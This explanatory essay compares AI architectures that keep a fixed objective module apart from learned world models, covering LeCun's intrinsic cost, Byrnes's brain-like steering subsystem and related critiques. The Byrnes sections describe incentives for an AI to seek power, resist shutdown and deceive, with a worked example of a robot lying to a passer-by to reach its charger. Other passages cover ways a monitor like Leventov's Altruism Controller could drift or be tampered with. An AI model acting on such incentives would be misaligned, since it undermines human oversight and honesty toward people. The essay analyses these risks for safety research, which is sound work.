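# AI designs that keep a fixed objective module apart from a trainable world model

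## The parts of an agent, and what "fixed" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximize a numerical reward. In the model-based form, the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. Some researchers have proposed model-based agents in which the small part that scores situations as good or bad never learns, while perception, prediction and the choice of actions keep changing with experience. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner at New York University and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, has proposed a design with a hardwired cost. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, expects programmers to write the reward function of future human-like AI by hand. It is still unclear whether a fixed objective in such designs keeps its meaning and influence while the rest of the agent learns.

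### A delivery robot, part by part

A robot that carries parcels through an office building gets far more numbers from its cameras and wheel sensors than it could plan with. A trained network, called the encoder, condenses them into a much shorter list, called the latent state. This list represents the robot's situation, including where it is, how the parcel is sitting, and whether somebody is in the way. Training, rather than an engineer, normally determines what each number in the list stands for.

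The world model is a second learned component. It takes the current latent state and an action the robot might take, and predicts the next latent state. LeCun defined the term in much the same way in a lecture covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), adding that a system with such a model can use it to plan. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) points out that control engineers have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. Learning the model from data is newer.

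The objective module gives the robot its reason to deliver parcels. It scores states or outcomes as good or bad, and no training during the agent's life alters it. It contains either a reward function, which scores what has just happened, or a cost function, which is the same rule with the sign reversed, so a reward of −10 is a cost of 10. LeCun uses costs and Byrnes uses rewards. Suppose the robot's rule assigns a cost of 10 when a parcel hits the floor, 1 for each step of delay, and 0 otherwise.

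The planner is the procedure that tries out action sequences in the world model and picks the one with the best score. Suppose there is a wet patch ahead of the robot. The world model predicts that going straight on will lead to a skid and a fallen parcel, and that going round by the lifts will add a delay of two steps. The planner compares the scores for these outcomes and chooses the lifts. The robot then carries out only the first action, looks again, and makes a new plan.

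Planning of this kind requires a rule that works on situations that have not happened. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward arrives from outside as a bare number, so the agent learns an action's reward by taking the action. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) contrasts this with LeCun's design, where the agent has the cost function itself and can apply it to predictions. This is not always possible. If the robot detects a fallen parcel through a physical switch, for example, an imagined fall does not trip the switch. Engineers can then train a reward predictor, a network that estimates the reward function's output for imagined states. The agent then has two versions of its objective, and the planner uses the trained one.

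Planning is also slow. A policy is a trained network that maps a state directly to an action. Engineers can train one to reproduce the planner's choices, so that the robot can steer around the wet patch without simulating anything. This is called an amortized policy. In the textbook chapter *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call the policy the core of a reinforcement learning agent because it "alone is sufficient to determine behavior". Agents that learn by trial and error and have no world model are called model-free.

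### Reward and value

The remaining component is the critic, also called a value function: a learned component that predicts future reward or cost. Two steps before the skid, the robot is rolling along a dry corridor with the parcel upright, and its present cost is 0. If it is going to carry straight on, it can expect a cost of 10 two steps from now. Designers usually discount later costs, here by a factor of 0.9 for each step. Counting the present state as step zero, the critic's estimate is

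0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

(Some textbooks start counting at the next step, so they discount the same cost only once and get 9.) The cost function outputs 0 and the critic outputs 8.1 for the same state, and both are right. A planner that can simulate only a few steps can add up the costs over those steps, then add the critic's estimate for everything after them.

Rewards come first logically, because values are predictions of reward. But Sutton and Barto stress that agents choose actions by value, and that values are much harder to get right because the agent has to keep re-estimating them from experience. In a design with a fixed objective, the reward of 10 is fixed, but the value of 8.1 is learned and depends on the state of the floor and the robot's own habits. If someone replaces the slippery tiles, the critic will keep predicting 8.1 until new experience corrects it.

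### The comparison with the brain

The designers borrow this division from a hypothesis about the brain. It holds that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate circuits that send out signals such as pain and hunger, while the cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, start life with almost no useful content and learn under the influence of those signals. Byrnes calls the innate part the steering subsystem and the rest the learning subsystem. Two neuroscientists, Chen and Macosko (2026), adopt the same division in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* and support it with cell atlases of the mouse brain. The innate regions contain the greatest variety of cell types, as one would expect of circuits with hundreds of separate jobs, whereas the cortex repeats much the same types throughout. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not prove it,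 and Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so they did not reach it independently. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". The designers also disagree about the anatomy. LeCun likens the hardwired cost to the amygdala, which Byrnes puts among the parts that learn. Evidence about the brain also does not settle whether the design would work in a machine.

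### Where a language model keeps its goal

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a simple example of the separation. A rule awards it +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Chen and Macosko compare that rule to the steering subsystem, since the trained network learns all the program's strategy to earn that reward.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, normally have no separate part that holds the objective once training ends. Developers first train a network to predict text. They then collect human judgments of its answers, fit a reward model to those judgments, and use the reward model to fine-tune the network. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says the system adjusts its parameters so that good outputs score higher and bad ones lower. After that, the reward signal is no longer used. Any goals the model then pursues are stored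 in the same weights, the network's adjustable numbers, as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry.

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, accordingly groups agents based on language models with systems that map a state to an action, which makes them policies in the sense above. In the conversation with Manyika, however, LeCun grants that some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to rate them, which brings back a scoring part at the time of use. But that scorer is itself trained, and it rates finished candidates, whereas a planner would score predicted states of the world.

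### Why designers want the separation

In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says he wants systems that are controllable and safe by design rather than by fine-tuning. There are several more specific arguments for this goal.

One advantage is that people can inspect the goal. Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like. The world model has millions of unlabelled entries and keeps changing as the agent runs, and Byrnes doubts that researchers could keep up with it by examining entries one at a time. The advantage is real but easy to overstate. A rule against hurting people needs a classifier that can recognise, for instance, a person in pain. Engineers train this classifier and then freeze it, but freezing a network doesn't make it easier to read. Even when a rule is written in plain code, reading it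 may not show what an agent will do to satisfy it. Chen and Macosko recall an AI in a boat-racing game that scored better by circling endlessly to collect power-ups than by winning the race. Byrnes thinks the slot will exist, but that nobody yet knows what to write in it.

Another argument for fixing the cost rule is that it prevents drift. If training could change the rule to lower the cost, the quickest solution would be a rule that always outputs zero. LeCun makes the hardwired cost untrainable for a similar reason, to prevent the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting toward bad behaviour.

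Designers also hope to change the goal without retraining the rest of the agent. The corridors stay the same whether the robot delivers parcels or collects them. In LeCun's diagrams, the task objective is a separate box beside "guardrail" objectives that express safety limits, and the world model passes its predictions to both. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this hope. The researchers trained a latent world model on recorded behaviour without reward labels, then used it to plan. Planning did better than model-free learning on unfamiliar layouts and needed less data, while model-free learning excelled where good data was plentiful. So a world model can be useful for goals that played no part in its training. But the critic and any policy have to be retrained for a new goal, because they learned from the old costs.

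### Four meanings of "fixed"

These arguments rely on different properties, and the word "fixed" covers all of them.

An objective module is *untrained* if no learning algorithm adjusts its parameters. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses "immutable" in this sense, explaining it as "not trainable". This is the easiest of the four properties to secure, since the programmer only has to leave the module out of the updates. An untrained module can still change, however. For example, innate drives change in strength at puberty, which Chen and Macosko liken to a program updating its variables rather than a network learning. Similarly, a robot's rule could penalize delay more heavily when the battery runs low.

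A fixed objective module can be *uneditable*, meaning that nobody, including the agent, can rewrite it. Textbook theory assumes that the agent can't. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. Their example robot earns 1 for each empty can it collects and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. It can search, wait or recharge, but it can't change the 3 to a 0. This is a mathematical convention, and a real robot with write access to its own disk may be able to make that change. Strict uneditability also conflicts with the hope of changing goals at will. LeCun asks for a cost that neither learning nor "external modifications" can change, which, read literally,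 would prevent even the owners from editing it. Presumably most designers want a module that authorised people can edit but the agent cannot. That requires access control and physical security, not just a separate box in a diagram.

An objective module can be fixed in the sense of being *stable in meaning*, so that its inputs keep representing the same things. Suppose the robot's rule reads the seventeenth number in the latent state. When the engineers wrote the rule, that number rose whenever the parcel tilted. The encoder keeps learning, and a month later the number tracks the brightness of the corridor. The rule's text hasn't changed, but it now penalizes the robot for bright light. An input's meaning can change even with a frozen encoder if the world changes. In an example from Chen and Macosko, caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature.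 Climate change has shifted the plants' timing relative to day length, but the caribou still migrate by day length.

Finally, the module can be *in control*, meaning that it continues to determine what the agent does. While the robot plans, every action depends on the module's scores. That dependence can end once a policy takes over. In the reactive mode of LeCun's architecture, the agent picks its action without using the world model or the cost module. Engineers could raise the penalty for a dropped parcel from 10 to 1,000, and the robot would drive exactly as before until further training changed the policy. An outdated critic causes a milder form of the same problem. A planner that simulates two steps and uses the critic for the rest will apply the new penalty to those two steps and the old one to everything after them.

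A module can be untrained and still lack the other three properties. For example, the robot's cost rule could be in a file that no training step changes, but the robot's own software could have permission to overwrite that file. The encoder that supplies the rule's inputs could retrain every night, and a policy that the engineers trained last spring could choose the robot's actions during the day.

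## LeCun's architecture with a hardwired cost and a trainable critic

LeCun's 2022 position paper proposes a design for an agent. LeCun credits almost all of its ideas to earlier researchers and expects that making the system work will probably take many years. The design includes a cost that neither training nor people can change, although almost everything that feeds this cost, weighs it or acts on it can change.

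### The modules and a planning episode

The agent has six modules. Perception contains the encoder, and the world model estimates what the sensors miss and predicts later states. The cost module reduces a state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. The actor plans actions and also holds the policies. A short-term memory stores states and their costs. The configurator adjusts the other modules for the current task.

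All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in a module's output would change the final cost. If the gradient shows that steering slightly further left would lower the predicted cost, the actor can change the plan in that direction without trying it in the real world.

The agent can act in two modes, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-1 a policy picks the action at once. Mode-2 uses the world model, and a planning episode has seven steps. For the delivery robot they would go as follows:

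1. **Perception.** The encoder turns the camera images into a latent state, and the cost module scores it.
2. **Action proposal.** The actor suggests a first sequence, such as driving straight on for five steps.
3. **Simulation.** The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. **Evaluation.** The cost module scores each predicted state, and the agent adds up the scores.
5. **Planning.** The actor alters the sequence to lower the total. It may have to go through steps 2 to 5 many times.
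6. **Acting.** The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, or the first few.
7. **Memory.** The robot stores the states and their costs, which it will use later to train the critic.

The cycle then repeats. LeCun says it differs from the control engineers' version because the world model and the cost function are learned. Calling the cost function learned is odd, since LeCun otherwise insists on a hardwired cost, and the description fits only the trainable critic, which is half of the cost module.

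### How the two halves of the cost fit together

The total cost of a state s is the sum of an intrinsic cost (IC) and a trainable cost (TC), which is the critic. Each of these is a weighted sum of submodules:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Each submodule supplies one drive, and the weights u and v set how much each drive counts. LeCun's examples of intrinsic drives include avoiding excessive force and heat, keeping the battery charged, standing up (for a robot with legs), curiosity, enjoying praise from people, and finding people's pain unpleasant. These drives would require very different engineering. A force sensor can measure an overload directly, whereas detecting a bystander's pain would need a frozen classifier. The paper doesn't give code for any of these drives.

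LeCun prefers an objective to a list of programmed behaviours because an agent with an objective can adapt when something unexpected happens. He also describes how people could teach the agent by example, by having it watch an expert and infer the objective the expert seems to be pursuing. The inferred objective becomes a submodule of the critic, so anything people teach the agent this way goes into the part that training can change.

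The critic learns from the agent's memory. During planning, the intrinsic cost module stores triplets (τ, s_τ, IC(s_τ)), where τ is the time, s_τ is the state at that time, and IC(s_τ) is its intrinsic cost. Later the critic retrieves a state and the intrinsic cost from δ steps afterwards, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error

(IC(s_τ₊δ) − TC(s_τ))².

Suppose the robot is rolling towards the wet patch at step 40, where the cost is 0, and drops the parcel at step 42, where the cost is 10. With δ = 2, the critic receives the state from step 40 and the target 10. If the critic predicted 4, the squared error is 36, and training raises the prediction. LeCun presents this as the simplest scheme and mentions others that predict discounted sums, like the 8.1 calculated earlier for the same corridor.

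The hardwired intrinsic cost supplies the critic's training targets, which is the main reason to expect the critic's estimates to agree with it. These targets can be wrong, though, because the memory also holds states that the world model only predicted, and the intrinsic cost scores those as well. If the world model wrongly predicts that dropped parcels bounce, the critic can learn to predict a low cost for dropping them.

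Byrnes raises a further problem. The critic learns from past states, while the planner searches many possible futures for the one with the lowest score. If the critic rates an unfamiliar situation far too favourably, the search will tend to find that situation and steer the agent towards it, and the agent would have no way to tell the error from a very good plan.

The trainable critic may also affect plans more than intended. As the equations are written, the agent in step 4 adds up C(s), including the critic's term, over all the predicted states. If three predicted states have intrinsic costs of 0, 0 and 10, a perfect critic that looks one step ahead gives 0, 10 and 0. The total is then 20, half of it from the critic, because one dropped parcel is counted twice. A builder can avoid this by adding the critic's estimate only after the last simulated state.

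### What the paper leaves movable

LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost (IC) "must be immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)". But the configurator sets the weights u and v so that the agent can concentrate on different subgoals at different times. The intrinsic cost can therefore change a great deal while every submodule inside it stays the same.

Suppose the robot has one submodule for harm and one for delay, and is choosing between two plans. In plan A, it squeezes past somebody on a ladder, which scores 1 for harm and 0 for delay. In plan B, it waits until the person has climbed down, which scores 0 for harm and 4 for delay. The table gives each plan's total cost under different pairs of weights, with the harm weight first.

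| Plan | Harm | Delay | Cost with (5, 1) | Cost with (2, 1) | Cost with (5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: squeeze past | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| B: wait | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The robot waits with weights (5, 1) but squeezes past the ladder with (2, 1), although the harm submodule gives the same score in both cases. An engineer could forbid the configurator to lower the harm weight below 5, but the last column shows that raising the delay weight to 2 has the same effect, because the robot chooses plan A whenever the harm weight is less than four times the delay weight. Freezing both weights isn't enough either. If the critic has a submodule for reaching the lifts by noon, and it adds 2 to the cost of waiting, plan B costs 6 and the robot squeezes past.

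Changing the weights also makes the critic's memories out of date. The stored intrinsic costs are weighted sums, so an episode with a harm score of 1 was stored as 5 under the first pair of weights but would be stored as 2 under the second. Unless the memory keeps the submodules' scores separately, the critic will learn from a mixture of costs computed with the old and new weights.

LeCun recognizes part of this problem. He warns that complex modulation of the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including the terms that serve as safety guardrails. He therefore suggests that the configurator should only reweight the intrinsic submodules, and that designers should reserve more elaborate adjustments for the critic. But the ladder example involves only reweighting, which this restriction still allows.

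LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a task into subgoals. How it is trained matters for safety, because a learned configurator could reduce the influence of the hardwired cost. If engineers trained it on the number of parcels delivered per hour, for example, it could learn to set a low harm weight because that gets parcels delivered sooner.

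LeCun argues that only a small part of the perceived world matters for any given task, so the configurator also primes the perception encoder to extract that part. A robot configured to handle parcels might encode the floor in detail and people only roughly, which would leave the harm submodule with little information about the people.

Training can affect the encoder too. In LeCun's paper, the agent can send the gradient of the cost back through perception and use it for learning as well as planning. The cost of being too close to a person can then fall either because the robot moves away or because its encoder outputs a greater distance. Suppose the encoder computes the person's nearness by multiplying a camera signal by an adjustable number w, and the cost equals that nearness. Reducing w from 1 to 0.9 cuts the cost by a tenth even if neither the robot nor the person moves.

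LeCun's paper centres on the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, and doesn't tell builders to train the encoder mainly on cost. JEPA encodes the present and the future separately and trains a predictor to get from one representation to the other. The training also rewards representations that carry a lot of information, since otherwise the encoders could make prediction trivial by outputting the same numbers for every scene. This discourages deleting the person from the latent state, but it doesn't stop the particular number used to compute the cost from shrinking.

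JEPA also drops details that it can't predict, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, and some of those details might matter to the cost. LeCun suggests training extra outputs to predict variables that designers already know to be relevant, which would make the encoder more likely to keep them. Designers could also easily block the cost gradient before it reaches the encoder. Neither measure would stop the meaning of the latent state from shifting as the encoder learns from new data.

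### A controller that stays fixed for life

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose a different answer to the configurator problem, which is to keep the controller's rules fixed throughout the agent's life. They divide the agent into a System A that learns by observing, a System B that learns by acting, and a controller, System M, that directs them both. System M receives simple signals such as prediction errors, energy levels and pain, along with the output of built-in detectors for things like faces. It decides when the agent should explore, plan or act, which data each part learns from, and what internal rewards it gets.

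Dupoux and colleagues propose finding these rules through an outer loop modelled on evolution, instead of having programmers write them. A set of parameters φ, comparable to a genome, specifies System M and the starting state of the other two systems. The agent spends its life learning in a simulated environment, and a fitness function then scores that whole life. A search procedure adjusts φ, and the process repeats. People would write only the fitness function and the environments.

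In this approach, a search would produce the drives that LeCun placed in a hardwired module in 2022. The drives would still be fixed during an agent's life, but the designers would express their intentions in the fitness function instead of in the drives themselves. That gives up much of the benefit of an objective that people can read, because a programmer knows what they meant by a harm rule they wrote but would have to work out what a rule from millions of simulated lives responds to.

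Dupoux and colleagues describe a related risk they call alignment hacking. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but animals act on internal signals that stand in for it. When those signals no longer suit the environment, they can lead to addiction and self-harm. Artificial agents with similar signals could go wrong in similar ways. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it. This sensible precaution is the opposite of the 2022 ban on external modification.

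This is still a sketch. A whole simulated life gives the outer loop only one data point, and Dupoux and colleagues think fully autonomous learning of this kind is probably decades away. LeCun and Malik did the work while they were at Meta, so the paper does not necessarily describe what AMI Labs is building.

### LeCun's safety claims since 2024

LeCun has described the safety of this architecture in much stronger terms than the 2022 paper uses. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, defines the guardrail objectives as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The agent applies the task cost to the final predicted state and the guardrail costs to every state along the way. This is an improvement for a delivery robot, for example, because a plan that involves knocking somebody over can't score well even if the robot arrives on time. When the agent plans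 at several levels of detail, each level has its own guardrails.

LeCun concludes in the slides that guardrails can make such systems "safe by construction". At most, that could be true of the states the agent predicts. If the world model fails to predict that a trolley will tip over, the guardrail scores a future in which the trolley stays upright. LeCun's list of unsolved problems includes planning with inaccurate world models and preventing bad plans where the model is uncertain.

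The result also depends on how the planner handles uncertainty. The slides allow it to plan for either the average case or the worst case. Suppose a short cut has a cost of 0 in nine out of ten predicted futures and 20 in the tenth, while a detour always has a cost of 4. The short cut's average cost is 2, so a planner that uses averages takes it, while a planner with the same guardrails that prepares for the worst case takes the detour.

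LeCun says designers will find the right guardrails by trial and error, with tests in closed-off environments, and compares the work to making laws. The comparison is reasonable, but legislators amend laws when people find loopholes, so somebody has to be able to change the guardrails. LeCun also wants the main AI systems to be open source, with shared guardrails, but anyone who can edit and run the code could presumably remove the guardrails. His answer to malicious users is that better-intentioned people will have AI police that defeat the malicious systems. That answer depends on the balance of power rather than on the architecture.

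In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own idea. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails and said that systems would also need many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives the example that a robot shouldn't swing its arm when people are nearby, especially if it is holding a kitchen knife.

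The knife rule is by far the easiest of these to write because it refers to an arm, a knife and the distance to the nearest person, and engineers can test it with dummies. With submission, it is unclear whom the robot should obey when two people give opposite orders. Submission can also conflict with empathy, as when an owner tells the robot to frighten a visitor. If both guardrails are terms in a weighted sum, whether the robot obeys depends on the weights.

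LeCun writes in the post that the system should be able to act only to complete objectives people give it, "subject to guardrails", which suggests something stricter than a weighted sum. If that means a hard limit, the robot would reject the plan of squeezing past the ladder no matter how much weight it gave to delay. This would be a better design for the most serious harms, but it would need a threshold, because nearly every action carries some small predicted risk and a robot that tolerated none could not move. The 2022 equations and most of the 2024 slides, however, describe costs to be minimized.

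*Safety vs Innovation?* (Daou, February 2026) describes a discussion about AI's future between LeCun, Bengio and Fadi Daou, the executive director of Globethics. Daou found their disagreement more compelling than their agreement. They differ over whether a powerful system should have goals in the world. LeCun wants to give it goals and put guardrails around them. Bengio expects current training methods to produce hidden goals, and favours what he calls Scientist AI, a system that models what is true without pursuing anything in the world. Bengio's proposal avoids the problem of writing the right cost for an agent, but his system couldn't run a robot that delivers parcels unless people added a part that acts.

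### Why ordinary drives could favour seeking power

Byrnes accepts much of LeCun's picture of how a brain-like agent would work, but he criticizes the intrinsic cost. He argues that several of the drives LeCun proposes would give an agent reasons to resist human control. A robot that dislikes an empty battery benefits from a guaranteed supply of electricity. If it expects that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to do so, or to get into a position where it doesn't need their permission. A robot that avoids pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it. A curious robot has a reason to escape from people who give it nothing interesting to do.

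AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being shut off because it can't fetch the coffee when it is dead.

Byrnes and LeCun disagree about the risk of a robot takeover. In the 2024 slides, LeCun says that fears of a takeover project human nature onto machines, and that intelligence does not go together with a desire to dominate, even in people. Byrnes's argument applies even without such a desire, to any agent that wants something, can plan far enough ahead, and understands that people might get in the way.

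Suppose that in LeCun's equations an empty battery has a cost of 10, and the robot estimates a 30% chance that nobody will come to recharge it. Waiting then has an expected cost of 3. Lying to a passer-by to get into the charging room reduces the battery cost to 0. The robot will still lie if a guardrail against deception adds a cost of 2 to that plan, but it will wait if the guardrail adds 4. A guardrail can therefore work only if it outweighs the drive to recharge in every situation the robot meets, including ones where the battery matters much more.

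The argument has little force for a robot that plans only two seconds ahead, because a key to the charging room can't help it in that time. But LeCun's agent is meant to minimize its intrinsic cost over the long run, and the critic predicts future costs so that the agent can weigh them in present decisions. A better critic makes the agent more useful, but also more likely to choose these plans.

One reply Byrnes considers is to remove hunger, pain and curiosity from the module. He answers that the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and that the problem isn't limited to these drives. An agent with the goal of designing a better solar cell would also benefit from more resources and from not being switched off. Tasks that people assign can produce the same incentives, so the point also matters for LeCun's later descriptions, which focus more on such tasks and less on animal drives.

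The other reply is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too and can still be excellent colleagues, so we should treat the machines well. Byrnes answers that most people also have innate drives towards kindness and friendship. Sociopaths feel hunger and curiosity too, but treating them kindly doesn't reliably make them kind in return. The agent would have to value people's welfare for its own sake, and Byrnes says nobody knows what code in the intrinsic cost module would make it do so.

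This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often an agent would act on them. Byrnes grants that humans, who have both selfish and social drives, are sometimes kind, and he takes this as some evidence that a good design exists. He disagrees with LeCun partly about the order of the work. If researchers solve perception, prediction and planning before the drives, they could end up with a working recipe for capable agents that don't care about people. They would then have to start their trial and error on the drives with those agents.

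### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov, another writer on AI safety, responded to Byrnes by suggesting an additional module called the Altruism Controller. It tracks how much the social drives contribute to the agent's plans compared with self-interested ones such as saving power, and keeps separate records for different situations and levels of planning. When the robot is working out how to move its arm, energy use will normally dominate, which is harmless. When it plans a whole day, the effect on people should usually count for more, unless no people are around.

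The module raises an alarm when the drives' shares of a plan's score differ from their usual pattern. If social drives normally account for 70% of the score of a day's plan but only 10% today, the agent stops and reconsiders at a higher level, or the configurator adjusts the actor to try to get a more considerate plan. In the charging-room example, the alarm could go off because the battery was the main factor in a decision that usually depends on people.

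This seems useful as a monitor, since nothing in the 2022 design checks which drives dominate. But the controller learns what is normal from the agent's own history, so a slow slide towards selfish plans could shift the baseline along with the behaviour. It also relies on the social submodules being accurate. If one of them classified sedated people as happy, a plan to sedate everybody would have a very high social share and raise no alarm.

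Leventov acknowledges that the module could fail and that the robot might tamper with it, but he adds that a robot able to do so could also tamper with the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost. He also thinks some conflict between drives may be desirable, because a perfectly obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. This last point is both a reply to Byrnes and an objection to LeCun's guardrail of submission.

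A more ambitious part of the proposal would add components to the critic to judge whether a plan shows sound ethics, scientific reasoning and understanding of other minds. Leventov admits that people disagree about these subjects and that the work would require much new science. Byrnes replied that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions counted, so disagreement wasn't the main obstacle.

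## Byrnes's brain-like AGI with a hand-coded steering system

Byrnes's own research is about the code he said he wouldn't know how to write for Leventov's module. He imagines that researchers have worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and have copied it in software, and he asks what reward function they should attach to it. He calls the result brain-like AGI, short for artificial general intelligence. Several of the fifteen posts in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the online series he revised in January 2026, are about neuroscience, because the human brain has to solve a problem that these programmers would also face. Genes build the brain's innate circuits before birth, yet those circuits somehow respond to ideas such as debt and popularity, which a person learns about only years later.

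### Two subsystems

According to *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume and the steering subsystem less than 10%. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes says all these parts "learn from scratch", although genes determine their learning rules and general layout.

The steering subsystem contains what Byrnes calls business logic, a programming term for code that meets specific practical requirements, such as attaching a particular form to every tax return from California. A simple biological rule produces goosebumps in the cold. A more elaborate one responds to undernourishment by causing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules control behaviour directly. Mice, for example, apparently have a brainstem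 circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, often a diving bird, and makes them run. Other rules train the learning subsystem, mostly through reward. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward gaining status, so similar learning algorithms would produce very different behaviour.

Byrnes compares species to support the emphasis on learning. The telencephalon, which largely overlaps with the cortex and striatum, takes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. This suggests that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon. A large cortex full of innate knowledge would fit the same figures, so they don't show that the telencephalon starts out blank.

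Byrnes also holds that every human motivation, including the desire for justice, comes ultimately from the steering subsystem. He argues this partly by pointing out that if MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it, always received a reward of 0, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice. That is true of MuZero, but it supports the claim about people only if the brain works similarly. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who divides the brain in much the same way as Byrnes, concludes that a copied cortex would be safe because, like a map lying on a table, it has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to use a cortex alone, so the danger depends on which steering subsystem people connect to it.

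### From a thought to a score

The mouse's bird detector shows why that connection is hard to make. The visual cortex may learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but nothing determines in advance which neurons will store the pattern, so no gene can connect them to the running-away circuit. The steering subsystem therefore has its own, cruder visual processor, the superior colliculus. Byrnes would give an AGI two sensory systems for the same reason. But a fixed processor can detect only things like shapes, tastes and pain, not abstract concepts such as debt.

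In Byrnes's model, the cortex acts as a thought generator. It contains the world model and proposes actions. It produces one thought at a time, which can be a plan, a memory, a belief about the present, or a mixture of these. Sensory input limits which thoughts it can produce. For example, a person at a desk in Boston can imagine scuba-diving off Madagascar but can't believe they are doing it.

Another set of learned components, the thought assessors, converts each thought into a form that innate circuits can use. Byrnes suggests that there are hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in and around the striatum. Each predicts one innate signal, such as a sweet taste, pain in the arm, or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. Together, their predictions form a scorecard, on which the thought "I'm going to eat that sweet" might score high for sweetness and low for pain. People can have endlessly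 many thoughts, but the scorecard always has the same entries in the same places, so genes can specify circuits that read it.

One assessor, the critic, estimates valence, meaning how good or bad the thought is overall. The steering subsystem combines the scorecard with its own readings of things like pain and hunger, and sends back the actual valence. If the valence is high, the thought persists and can control the muscles. If it is low, the thought generator replaces the thought with another. For example, if someone thinks of going to the gym and then of going to a café, the thought with the higher valence survives.

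| Part | Does it learn? | What it receives | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought generator | Yes | Sensory input, valence | Thoughts, commands to the muscles |
| Thought assessors | Yes | The current thought, correct values from the steering subsystem | The scorecard |
| Steering subsystem | Mostly not | The scorecard, its own senses | Valence, correct values for the assessors, hormones, reflexes |

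LeCun's intrinsic cost scores predicted states of the world, whereas Byrnes's steering subsystem scores thoughts. The same event can therefore get different scores depending on how the agent thinks about it. A run in the rain may seem unpleasant when thought of as "getting soaked" but attractive when thought of as "training for the marathon".

### How an assessor learns

Each assessor is built around what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. His example in *The short-term predictor* (Byrnes, 2026) is a person on a golf course who often hears "Fore!" and gets hit in the face half a second later. After a few such accidents, the person flinches at the shout.

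The circuit needs a supervisor (the innate signal of the blow), a context (a large collection of other brain signals, most of them irrelevant) and an output (the prediction). In the simplest version, the circuit tracks which context signals tend to fire 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and strengthens their connections to the output, so that they trigger the flinch in advance. This is supervised learning, which is faster than learning from reward because the error shows how the output should have been different, whereas a bad reward shows only that something went wrong.

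The genes have to specify the supervisor and the learning rule, but not which context signals will matter. The context can include neurons in the cortex that have come to represent "I am playing golf" or "this room has a low ceiling", even if none of the person's ancestors saw a golf club. A hardwired flinch works from birth, but it can't use these concepts.

### Feeding the prediction back

A flinch needs only a fraction of a second's warning, but most plans take longer to produce results. *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (Byrnes, 2024) describes a predictor whose output goes to the steering subsystem and helps determine the predictor's own training target. A fixed rule in the steering subsystem switches between two modes. Most of the time it selects "defer-to-predictor mode", in which the subsystem treats the prediction as the correct value. When the subsystem's own sensory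 inputs provide better information, the rule selects "override mode", and the subsystem substitutes another value. In both modes, the chosen value becomes the predictor's training target.

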